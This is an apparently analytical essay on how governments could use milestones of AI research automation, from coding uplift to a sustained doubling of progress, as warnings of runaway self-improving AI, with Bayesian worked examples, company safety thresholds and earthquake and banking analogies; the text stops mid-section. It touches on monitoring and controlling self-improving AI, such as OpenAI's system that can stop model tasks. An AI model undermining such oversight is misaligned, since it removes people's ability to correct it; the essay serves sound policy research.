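# Early milestones of AI research automation: how much warning they give and how much they prove

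## What a warning of runaway AI progress has to do

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that build the most capable models already rely on it. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, progress could outrun the institutions that should oversee it, so governments have a particular reason to follow this automation. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by Alan Chan and co-authors, describes the mechanism. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, automating the work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, and each better model would make that workforce more effective.

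Nobody knows whether runaway AI progress will happen. A government that wants warning of it can watch for milestones, which are observable stages of AI research automation. A milestone becomes a trigger once a government has attached a response to it in advance, such as an inspection or a duty to report. A useful milestone needs both lead time, which is the time between the milestone and any runaway that follows, and diagnostic value, which is how much seeing the milestone should change the probability of a runaway. Milestones with more lead time tend to have less diagnostic value.

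### What AI researchers do, and what AI now does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. It counts coding as part of experiment design, but coding should be a separate category because AI has advanced furthest there.

An idea might be a prediction that a certain training technique will improve performance, or a guess at why a model behaves as it does. AI gives some help at this stage. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts, though this is a much narrower job than deciding what a laboratory should work on. Designing an experiment means deciding what to compare and assembling the data, some of which AI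 systems now generate. Running one can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run needs people to spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in. When Chan and colleagues wrote, there was little evidence on how well AI does this. In analysis, AI systems draw charts and find patterns across many runs.

Coding has changed the quickest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes staff who at first copied short snippets from a chatbot into a text editor, then used agents that wrote whole files, and now use agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. According to GovAI, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. But an outside assessment of Anthropic found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training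 on its own, according to a response by company co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

This unevenness creates bottlenecks, which are inputs or steps that AI does not speed up and that limit the gain from speeding up the others. A researcher whose code is ready in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for a training run to finish or for chips to become available.

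### Runaway acceleration and "intelligence explosion"

Runaway acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up because AI does the research, without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The condition about outside inputs is essential because a company that doubles its pace by buying several times as many chips will stop accelerating when it stops buying more.

The definition follows what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls "self-sustaining acceleration". The paper's test is whether a technology's growth rate rises as the technology improves, with outside inputs held fixed. If the rate falls, progress fizzles out. If it stays the same, growth is exponential, which may be fast but is steady. Progress feeds on itself only if the rate rises. Full automation of research does not guarantee that result, since ideas may become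 harder to find or a bottleneck may limit progress. Even if acceleration begins, it may not last, because the strength of the feedback can change.

Writers on the subject more often use the phrase "intelligence explosion", which goes back to the computer scientist I. J. Good in the 1960s, but they mean different things by it. GovAI uses it to mean the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses it more loosely, to cover any feedback loop that makes AI progress very fast.

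Some invented doubling times show how much these differ. Suppose that capabilities, on some agreed scale, double in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The intervals add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. That is an explosion in Cunningham's sense. Now suppose the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, and so on, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months. Progress still speeds up without end, but the sum of the intervals grows without limit, so there is no date by which capabilities become infinite. This is runaway acceleration without an explosion in Cunningham's sense, though it would soon fit GovAI's phrase. A burst that packed five years of progress into five months and then stopped would be an explosion in GovAI's sense but not runaway acceleration.

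No real quantity reaches infinity, so the mathematical definition describes a curve in a model, not an event an official could observe. An official could observe years' worth of progress happening within months, which would be alarming whether or not it continued. Early milestones are supposed to help answer the narrower question of whether progress keeps accelerating on its own.

### Four milestones

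Four stages, earliest first, cover most of the range.

1. **Modest coding uplift.** Coding uplift is how many times more coding work a person gets done in a given time with AI than without it. An uplift of 1.2x means 20% more.
2. **AI writes most of a developer's code**, a developer being a company that builds AI models.
3. **AI leads about a quarter of research work, under human supervision.** People set the goals and check the results, while AI carries the work between.
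4. **A sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that is due to AI.** This is a fact about results, where the earlier milestones concern how people and machines divide the work.

By mid-November 2026 there were reports of all four milestones, and the clearest came from a single company, Anthropic. It stated in June that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Volume of code is a poor measure of work done, but it would have to be a very poor one for the true uplift to be below 1.2x. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of Google's new code, which puts Google at the threshold at most. On the third milestone, GovAI reports that Anthropic put the share of its research work that AI completes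 with only high-level supervision at 26% in August, up from about 1% earlier in the year.

The newest report on the fourth milestone, the doubling, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. It judged that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speed-up was due to AI. The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Also, if the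 pace has just doubled and AI accounts for most but not all of the increase, the part due to AI is somewhat less than a doubling. The fourth milestone is therefore probably close at one company, but this evidence doesn't establish that it has been passed.

The first three reports rely on figures that a company chose to publish about itself. METR, an outside group, judged the fourth, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

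### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that defines dangerous levels of capability and commits the company to protections when a model reaches them. The levels for AI research work much like triggers, except that the company sets the level, judges whether a model has reached it and chooses the response.

The threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is close to the fourth milestone. In February 2026, Anthropic worded it as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, the company clarified that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling its researchers' productivity. The difference is large, because researchers can become twice as productive while scarce chips hold progress back. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on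 the cusp of RSI?* that, by the time it reaches the threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

Whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold is in dispute. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two and the remark that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on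 where the company stands in relation to its policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of AI self-improvement capability, High and Critical. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either a "superhuman research-scientist" agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. High is therefore around the second and third milestones, and Critical, at five times the 2024 pace, is well beyond the fourth.

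OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026 and quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the High threshold. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. Before widening Astra's internal use, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI itself decides whether a model meets the threshold. A critical essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that outside bodies had evaluated the earlier GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber capabilities but not for self-improvement.

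Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets two "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research, one for acceleration and one for automation. At these levels, a model's research abilities could, if mismanaged, "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level, intended to trigger before a model could reach that level unnoticed between two assessments. It may also use its own record of speeding up research as evidence, reasoning that no outsider is likely to try harder at this than Google does. A model that reaches a critical level needs deployment safeguards before external release or high-risk internal use, but Google DeepMind does not require them for further development.

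FutureSearch, a forecasting service, reports that the autumn 2026 model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. According to the blog post *2027*, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The two statements are compatible, because a company can use AI to build AI without having reached the levels it has set.

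None of the three companies has set a critical threshold at modest coding uplift or at the share of code that AI writes. If a government adopted their thresholds, most would be reached only late in the automation of AI research.

### Why early and late milestones fail differently

An early milestone is compatible with many more futures than a late one. Modest coding uplift will appear if a runaway is coming, but also if AI is just a good tool that makes programmers steadily more productive, or if faster coding merely lengthens the queue of experiments waiting for chips. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes how observers interpret the same facts differently. Some see the first stage of Good's feedback loop, while others compare AI tools to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. Both groups expect coding uplift, so observing it cannot settle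 their disagreement.

A sustained doubling of progress due to AI rules out much more, including the future in which faster code only lengthens the queue. It also makes the comparison with spreadsheets look strained. The remaining possibilities are a runaway and a large gain that levels off, and even the latest of the four milestones doesn't settle which will happen. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a milestone favors a runaway. It is the probability of seeing the milestone if a runaway is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if none is.

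Late milestones are stronger evidence of runaway progress but give less warning, and measurement shortens that warning further because it takes time to confirm that a doubling is sustained. The speed-up that METR described in November 2026 had begun around October 2025. If a runaway had started a year after the speed-up began, the finding would have been published too late to serve as a warning.

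A warning can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a trigger that fires when no runaway acceleration follows, even if the measurement was accurate. This would happen if a government tied inspections to a coding uplift of 1.2x and the gains levelled off after reaching it. A miss is a runaway acceleration for which no trigger fired in time to act. A government that waits for a confirmed doubling could get its confirmation and still be drafting the law when progress runs away. How early a trigger must fire depends on the response. A demand for a company's records may need days and a statute more than a year, so the same trigger can be early enough for the demand but too late for the statute.

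A false alarm is harder to recognise than a miss, which becomes apparent soon enough. If a trigger fires three years before a runaway, nobody can distinguish it from a false alarm during those years.

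## Calculating what a milestone says about what follows

An official who sees a milestone cannot yet know whether it is a false alarm, but can work out how likely a runaway has become. The calculation starts from the prior, which is the probability the official gave to a runaway before seeing the milestone. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, combines the prior with the milestone's likelihood ratio. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

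odds after seeing the milestone = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A milestone with a likelihood ratio of 18 multiplies those odds by 18, giving 4.5, which corresponds to a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82%.

### The four milestones worked through

The table applies the rule to the four milestones for an imagined observer who has not yet seen any of them and starts from a prior of 20%. All of its numbers illustrate how the calculation works and are not estimates of what will happen.

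| Milestone | Probability if a runaway is coming | Probability if none is coming | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a runaway after seeing it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest coding uplift | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 22% | Four years |
| AI writes most of a developer's code | 0.97 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 29% | Two years |
| AI leads about a quarter of research work | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 44% | One year |
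| Sustained doubling of progress due to AI | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 82% | Three months |

Counting cases in 1,000 hypothetical futures, 200 of which contain a runaway, gives the same answers. Coding uplift appears in 198 of the 200 runaway futures but also in 720 of the other 800, so a runaway follows in 198 of the 918 futures with coding uplift, or 22%. The doubling appears in 180 of the runaway futures and 40 of the others, so a runaway follows in 180 of the 220 futures with the doubling, or 82%.

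Most of the information arrives after most of the time has passed. Waiting from the first milestone to the third takes three of the four years, during which the probability rises from 22% to 44%. Waiting for the doubling then takes nine of the remaining twelve months.

The 82% depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that AI doubles the pace of progress even though no runaway is coming. Nobody knows this number well. If it were 0.15, the likelihood ratio would fall to 6 and the final probability to 60%. If it were 0.02, the final probability would be 92%. The conclusion that coding uplift is weak evidence depends much less on the exact numbers. Even if uplift had only a 0.70 chance of appearing without a runaway, seeing it would raise the probability of a runaway from 20% to just 26%.

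### Milestones that every runaway must pass

Coding uplift is close to a necessary milestone, one that every runaway must pass, because it is hard to see how AI could take over AI research without first making programmers somewhat faster. A strictly necessary milestone has a probability of 1 if a runaway is coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 divided by its probability if none is coming. With that probability at 0.90, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.11, however carefully anyone measures the uplift.

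The absence of a necessary milestone is much more informative than its arrival. In the example, the probability of seeing no coding uplift is 0.01 if a runaway is coming and 0.10 if none is. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, which cuts the odds of a runaway from 0.25 to 0.025 and the probability from 20% to about 2%. The observer expected uplift with a probability of 92%, so its absence would be much more surprising than its arrival.

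Coding uplift has already appeared, so its absence can no longer be a reason to doubt a runaway, but the same reasoning applies to other requirements. CSET lists three abilities that AI systems will probably need before they can automate most of AI research: finishing tasks that take people months, handling messy tasks with vague goals and no clear test of success, and learning new facts and skills as they work. If AI systems still lacked one of these abilities after years of improvement in coding, that would be stronger evidence against a runaway than modest coding uplift is for one.

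A milestone's absence is evidence only against a runaway so close that the milestone should already have happened. In the example, coding uplift comes four years before the runaway, so its absence today would be evidence against a runaway within the next four years. The doubling comes three months before, so its absence today is hardly any evidence against a runaway next year.

The observer must also be able to tell whether the milestone has been reached. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Suppose an outsider has a 50% chance of hearing about coding uplift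 when it happens. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability of a runaway from 20% to 19%, whereas confirming that no uplift had happened would lower it to 2%. Most of the reassurance from a missing milestone therefore depends on access to the companies.

### Why the likelihood ratios cannot be multiplied together

The four milestones are far from independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios gives the wrong probability for someone who has seen all four. A company where AI leads a quarter of the research, for example, almost certainly has AI writing most of its code. The product of the ratios is about 101, which would raise 20% to 96%. That result would be correct only if passing one milestone made the next no more likely once we knew whether a runaway was coming.

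If no company reaches a later milestone without passing the earlier ones, the doubling's ratio of 18 already includes the evidence from the earlier milestones. An observer who watched all four happen should end at 82%, the same as someone who heard only of the doubling. To update step by step, the observer has to use the probability of each milestone given the ones already passed. Among futures in which AI leads a quarter of research, about 95% (0.90/0.95) of the runaway ones go on to the doubling, compared with about 17% (0.05/0.30) of the others. That step has a ratio of 5.7, and multiplying it by the ratio of 3.2 for AI leading a quarter of research gives 18.

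The same mistake is easy to make with real reports. Anthropic's figures on the first three milestones all describe one company using one family of models. Together they are stronger evidence than any one alone, but much weaker than three independent findings.

The time between milestones may be more informative than the milestones alone. CSET arranges the tasks of AI research as a ladder, which runs from engineering at the bottom through running experiments and coming up with ideas to setting research strategy at the top. In January 2026 it knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and it warned that evidence of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, it suggested watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs. In the illustrative example, two years separate the first two milestones and one year separates the second from the third. If the real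 gaps were lengthening, an observer should be less worried than the table implies.

The table also treats each milestone as either seen or not seen, which discards information, since an uplift of 5x is stronger evidence than one of 1.2x. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the size of measured coding uplift as one of three anchors for predicting when AI will be able to automate coding. The group prefers uplift in one respect to the length of task that AI can complete, because there is less uncertainty about how much uplift would correspond to automated coding. Predicting when coding will be automated does not establish whether a runaway will follow.

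### Where the prior comes from

The starting figure of 20% happens to match a survey result in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, how likely it was that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. This meant that effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms, so doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms quadruples it. The median expert gave the speedup a probability of 20%, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

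A threefold acceleration could happen without a runaway. It could end after two years, or come partly from extra spending on chips, though both groups thought a large acceleration in that spending was unlikely. A runaway might also begin after 2029. The survey gives a rough idea of informed people's starting estimates, and with so few participants, a handful of changed answers could shift the medians. METR describes the results as only suggestive.

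The participants also said how their forecasts would change if AI reached certain levels of research ability. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the median probability of a threefold acceleration would be 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. By Bayes' rule, these answers imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and barely above 1 for the experts, though the medians with and without the milestone may come from different people. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that take about a day. Many participants already expected this to happen by 2027, and a widely expected milestone carries little information.

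The interviews by Field and colleagues show that researchers disagree widely, though they contain no numerical probabilities. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 of the transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth, which suggests that many researchers think it is possible but don't think it likely. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs.

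Some interviewees at the companies said they were confident because they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. Both explanations could be true. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the counts cannot show how common each view is among researchers.

Other estimates are higher or answer a different question. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a probability of about 60% that software progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, once AI had fully automated AI research. Its median estimate is that progress would first speed up to eight times the 2020–2024 pace. Because the 60% assumes full automation, it is not directly comparable with the 20%. Someone who gave full automation a one-in-three chance,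 and thought a runaway impossible without it, would also arrive at 20%. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be strengthening. In a later Forecasting Research Institute panel, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters agreed on most questions. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

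How much does the choice of prior matter? The next table keeps the illustrative likelihood ratios and changes only the starting point.

| Prior | After coding uplift | After AI writes most code | After AI leads a quarter of research | After the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9% | 12% | 22% | 61% |
| 20% | 22% | 29% | 44% | 82% |
| 50% | 52% | 62% | 76% | 95% |

The observers who start at 8% and 50% are 42 percentage points apart. After AI leads a quarter of research, the gap grows to 54 points, even though both have seen the same evidence and agree on how strong it is. After the doubling, they are still 34 points apart. Because the evidence multiplies both observers' odds by the same number, they can both update correctly and still disagree for a long time.

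An official who raises a published forecast because of coding uplift also risks counting the same evidence twice. People who answered a survey in 2025 knew that programmers were already using AI, and one participant in METR's pilot called "superhuman coding" essentially the baseline scenario. Their forecasts of 20% and 8% therefore already took much of the early evidence into account.

### Disagreement about what the evidence means

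The imagined observers so far have agreed on the likelihood ratios, but real observers don't. At CSET's workshop in July 2025, participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society often misunderstood each other because they had different ideas of how automation works. CSET describes four of them.

- AI does a growing share of the research. The gain in productivity might start at 20%, then reach 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times, because faster progress clears away each bottleneck.
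- AI does a growing share of the research, but the results are too meagre to drive further improvement, and capabilities level off early.
- Bottlenecks set the pace. CSET names this picture after Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science about systems in which only some components get faster.
- People keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may be very rapid, but people remain central to it.

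Even a large share of AI-led research would not settle which picture is right. Suppose two observers both put the probability of a runaway at 20%, then learn that AI leads a quarter of a company's research. Both give this milestone a probability of 0.95 if a runaway is coming. The first observer thinks AI could hardly get so far otherwise, and gives the milestone a probability of only 0.10 if no runaway is coming. The second thinks this quarter consists of the easy tasks, which AI would take over in any case, and gives it 0.90. The first observer therefore moves to 70% and the second to 21%. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show that people can start with the same estimate, see the same data, calculate correctly and still reach very different conclusions.

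Both camps at the workshop could also explain away evidence against their views. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted that the models would soon catch up. When AI took over more research tasks, those expecting fast progress saw the start of a feedback loop, while those expecting slow progress replied that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. CSET concluded that new data may not settle the dispute, and that an extreme scenario may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

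AI Futures' experience fits this conclusion. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the group's model had shifted its median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years since April 2025. The new empirical evidence had shifted that date by less.

METR's pilot gives some reason to be less pessimistic. Success on month-long projects would shrink the gap between the two groups' medians from 12 points to 2.5, so both groups would treat at least one observation as important. But another condition had the opposite effect. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. A milestone helps settle the disagreement only if people with rival views predict different things about it.

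CSET suggests that if researchers kept having to take on new types of work as AI automated the old ones, this would be evidence that people will remain central. Field and colleagues also asked their interviewees what would change their minds. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews, but interviewees usually wanted much more than a modest uplift. One professor wanted to see 10,000 lines of code without an error. Interviewees in five transcripts mentioned demonstrations such as a new algorithm or a model trained by AI on its own. Such answers are most useful when people write them down before the result arrives, because the result is then harder to reinterpret.

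### Evidence from earthquakes and banking crises

In other fields, forecasters can count how often a signal came before the event and how often no event followed. Data from two of these fields show the trade-off between lead time and diagnostic value.

Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake as it begins and send alerts that travel faster than the strong shaking. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated the longest warning that an ideal system with no delays could give. They assumed that large and small earthquakes start the same way, so a system cannot predict the final size and can only follow the rupture as it grows. Each user picks a level of ground acceleration, measured as a percentage of gravity (%g), and receives an alert once the earthquake is large enough or close enough to produce it.

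In one scenario, a rupture starts off northern California and runs along the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco, reaching magnitude 8. A user in San Francisco who set the alert threshold at 2%g (light shaking) would have 48 seconds before shaking of that strength arrived. The warning is 33 seconds at 5%g, 19 at 10%g, and only 8 at 20%g (very strong shaking). The drawback of the low setting is that most earthquakes that set off an alert stop growing before they become dangerous. As with the milestones, the dangerous cases pass through the same early stages as the harmless ones. In a follow-up, *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy*, Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues (2019) found that alerting well below the level that causes damage produced many false alerts but the fewest misses and the best overall performance.

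Better analysis can also improve the trade-off. *Improving the Rapidity of Magnitude Estimation for Earthquake Early Warning Systems*, a study for Japanese railways, found that the first seconds of an earthquake contain more information about its magnitude than researchers had thought. The study's method reduced missed warnings by about 21% in the data analysed. By analogy, analysing early AI milestones more closely might make them more diagnostic without reducing lead time, for instance by separating uplift on routine code from uplift on difficult research.

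The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The physical relation between an earthquake's size and the shaking it causes stays the same from one earthquake to the next, while the methods of AI research change constantly. A train operator who slows a train after an alert soon finds out whether it was necessary and can resume service, but it may take years to learn whether an AI alarm was justified. Above all, Minson and colleagues could use 48,841 recordings from 1,875 earthquakes to check when strong shaking arrives.

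Banking crises are a closer match, because they build up over years, people cause them, and governments need time to respond. *Evaluating EWIs* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes choosing an early warning indicator (EWI) as a trade-off between correct predictions and false alarms. The likelihood ratio is the rate of correct predictions divided by the rate of false alarms.

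Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, found that the best indicator depends on how far ahead one needs to look. The credit-to-GDP gap works best at longer horizons and the debt service ratio at shorter ones. The gap measures how far the ratio of lending to GDP has risen above its long-term trend, and the debt service ratio is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments.

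*Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012), an early draft of the study, gives figures for 27 economies and 25 crises. It scores each indicator by the probability that the indicator is higher at a given time before a crisis than in a normal period, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. The debt service ratio scored close to 90% one quarter before a crisis, but its score fell steadily at longer horizons and was no longer statistically significant by the end of the fifth year. The credit gap stayed around 80%, with a high of 84% in the second year before a crisis and a low of 75% in the fifth.

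The most accurate signal, the debt service ratio, was thus of limited use. It is at its best less than a year before a crisis, but international rules give banks a year to comply when regulators tell them to hold more capital. The credit gap was somewhat less accurate at its best but gave regulators time to act. Its score also fell far less when measured further ahead of the event than the likelihood ratios in the AI example do, so early signals are not always nearly worthless. A plausible reason is that excessive lending helps cause banking crises, while modest coding uplift would happen in almost any future with useful AI.

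Banking also has linked signals. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* explains that rapid lending leads to higher debt payments later, so the two indicators partly reflect the same boom. They still predict crises better together than alone. Linked signals can therefore be worth collecting, provided nobody treats each as independent evidence. Even a good indicator leaves the timing uncertain. BIS's *What do EWIs tell us* notes many cases where indicators crossed their thresholds and no crisis followed within three years. In some of them no crisis ever came, and in others it came five or six years after the signal.

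Twenty-five crises are too few to estimate an indicator's success rate precisely. If an indicator caught 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 61% to 91%, assuming the crises were independent. The real uncertainty is greater because crises spread between countries. There have been no AI runaways, so the column of probabilities for a coming runaway comes entirely from models and judgement.

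Historical evidence is a little more useful for estimating the other column, the chance of seeing a milestone when no runaway is coming. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies have arguably fed back into their own improvement, and that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors this feedback has been well short of self-sustaining. Early gains from better tools are therefore common and usually harmless. But none of those technologies went on to lead research into itself, so the historical record helps least with the late milestones, where a small change in the assumed probability changes the answer most.

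## Tracing faster coding through to faster research

Coding uplift is weak evidence of a runaway partly because it may do little to speed up AI progress. Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was holding research back. Faster research then speeds up AI progress only to the extent that computing power, data and training time allow.

### From coding to research work

Amdahl's law, the computer-science principle behind one of CSET's four pictures of automation, shows how much of a coding gain reaches research as a whole. If coding took a share *s* of research time before AI, and the coding uplift is *u*, then:

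speed-up of research work = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/u)

The denominator is the time a project now takes, as a fraction of the time it used to take. The coding part shrinks from s to s/u, while the rest takes as long as before.

Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 30% of research time. A 100-hour project then contains 30 hours of coding and 70 hours of other work, such as choosing what to test and making sense of the results. With a coding uplift of 1.2x, the coding takes 25 hours and the whole project takes 95, a speed-up of 1.05x. With an uplift of 4x, the project takes 77.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.29x. If coding took no time, the project would still take 70 hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1.43x. Coding uplift alone cannot double the speed of research unless coding originally took more than half the time.

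The formula needs the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI arrived. After a 4x uplift, coding takes only 7.5 of the 77.5 hours, or about 10%. An official who asked researchers how they spend their time today and put that 10% into the formula would get a speed-up of 1.08x instead of 1.29x.

When AI takes over some tasks, human researchers can concentrate on those that remain, as Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Amdahl's law already accounts for this. The 1.29x speed-up means that people have 29% more time for everything except coding. The ceiling on the speed-up rises only when AI speeds up other kinds of work too. If AI made 60% of the work four times as fast, the speed-up would be 1.82x, and at 90% it would be 3.08x.

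*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this shift into an economic model. As AI improves, it does more research with each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The number of tasks AI helps with can therefore matter more than how much it speeds up any one of them. In the example, doubling the coding uplift from 4x to 8x would cut the project to 73.75 hours. Keeping the uplift at 4x and doubling the speed of 10 hours of other work would cut the project to 72.5 hours.

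Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work in research stays the same. The formula understates the gain if faster coding lets people try approaches that used to be too laborious, and overstates it if AI-written code takes longer to check.

### What happens to the extra code

Most of the evidence on how faster coding affects later stages of work comes from ordinary software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

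Together, all three multiplied the lines of code by about 17. Commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, rose by 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The data cannot show whether the extra apps were poor or people had not yet discovered them.

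These results fit the illustrative share of 30% well. Under Amdahl's law, if 17 times as many lines of code led to 1.3 times as many releases, coding would have been about 25% of the work. Using commits instead of lines gives about 36%. This is only a rough check, because neither lines nor commits directly measure coding speed.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage in terms of complements and substitutes. Two inputs are complements if more of one is worth little without more of the other, like bakers and ovens. They are substitutes if one can do the other's job. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is zero when replacement is impossible, below 1 for complements, and above 1 for substitutes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. With an elasticity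 that low, even unlimited automation of the early stages yields only a finite gain in finished software.

These data have two important limits as evidence about AI research. They leave out software that companies write for internal use, which includes most of the code that AI companies use to train models. Also, an AI company can benefit from an improved training method without the public discovering it, so the weak demand for new apps has no direct counterpart in AI research.

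In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before they join the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

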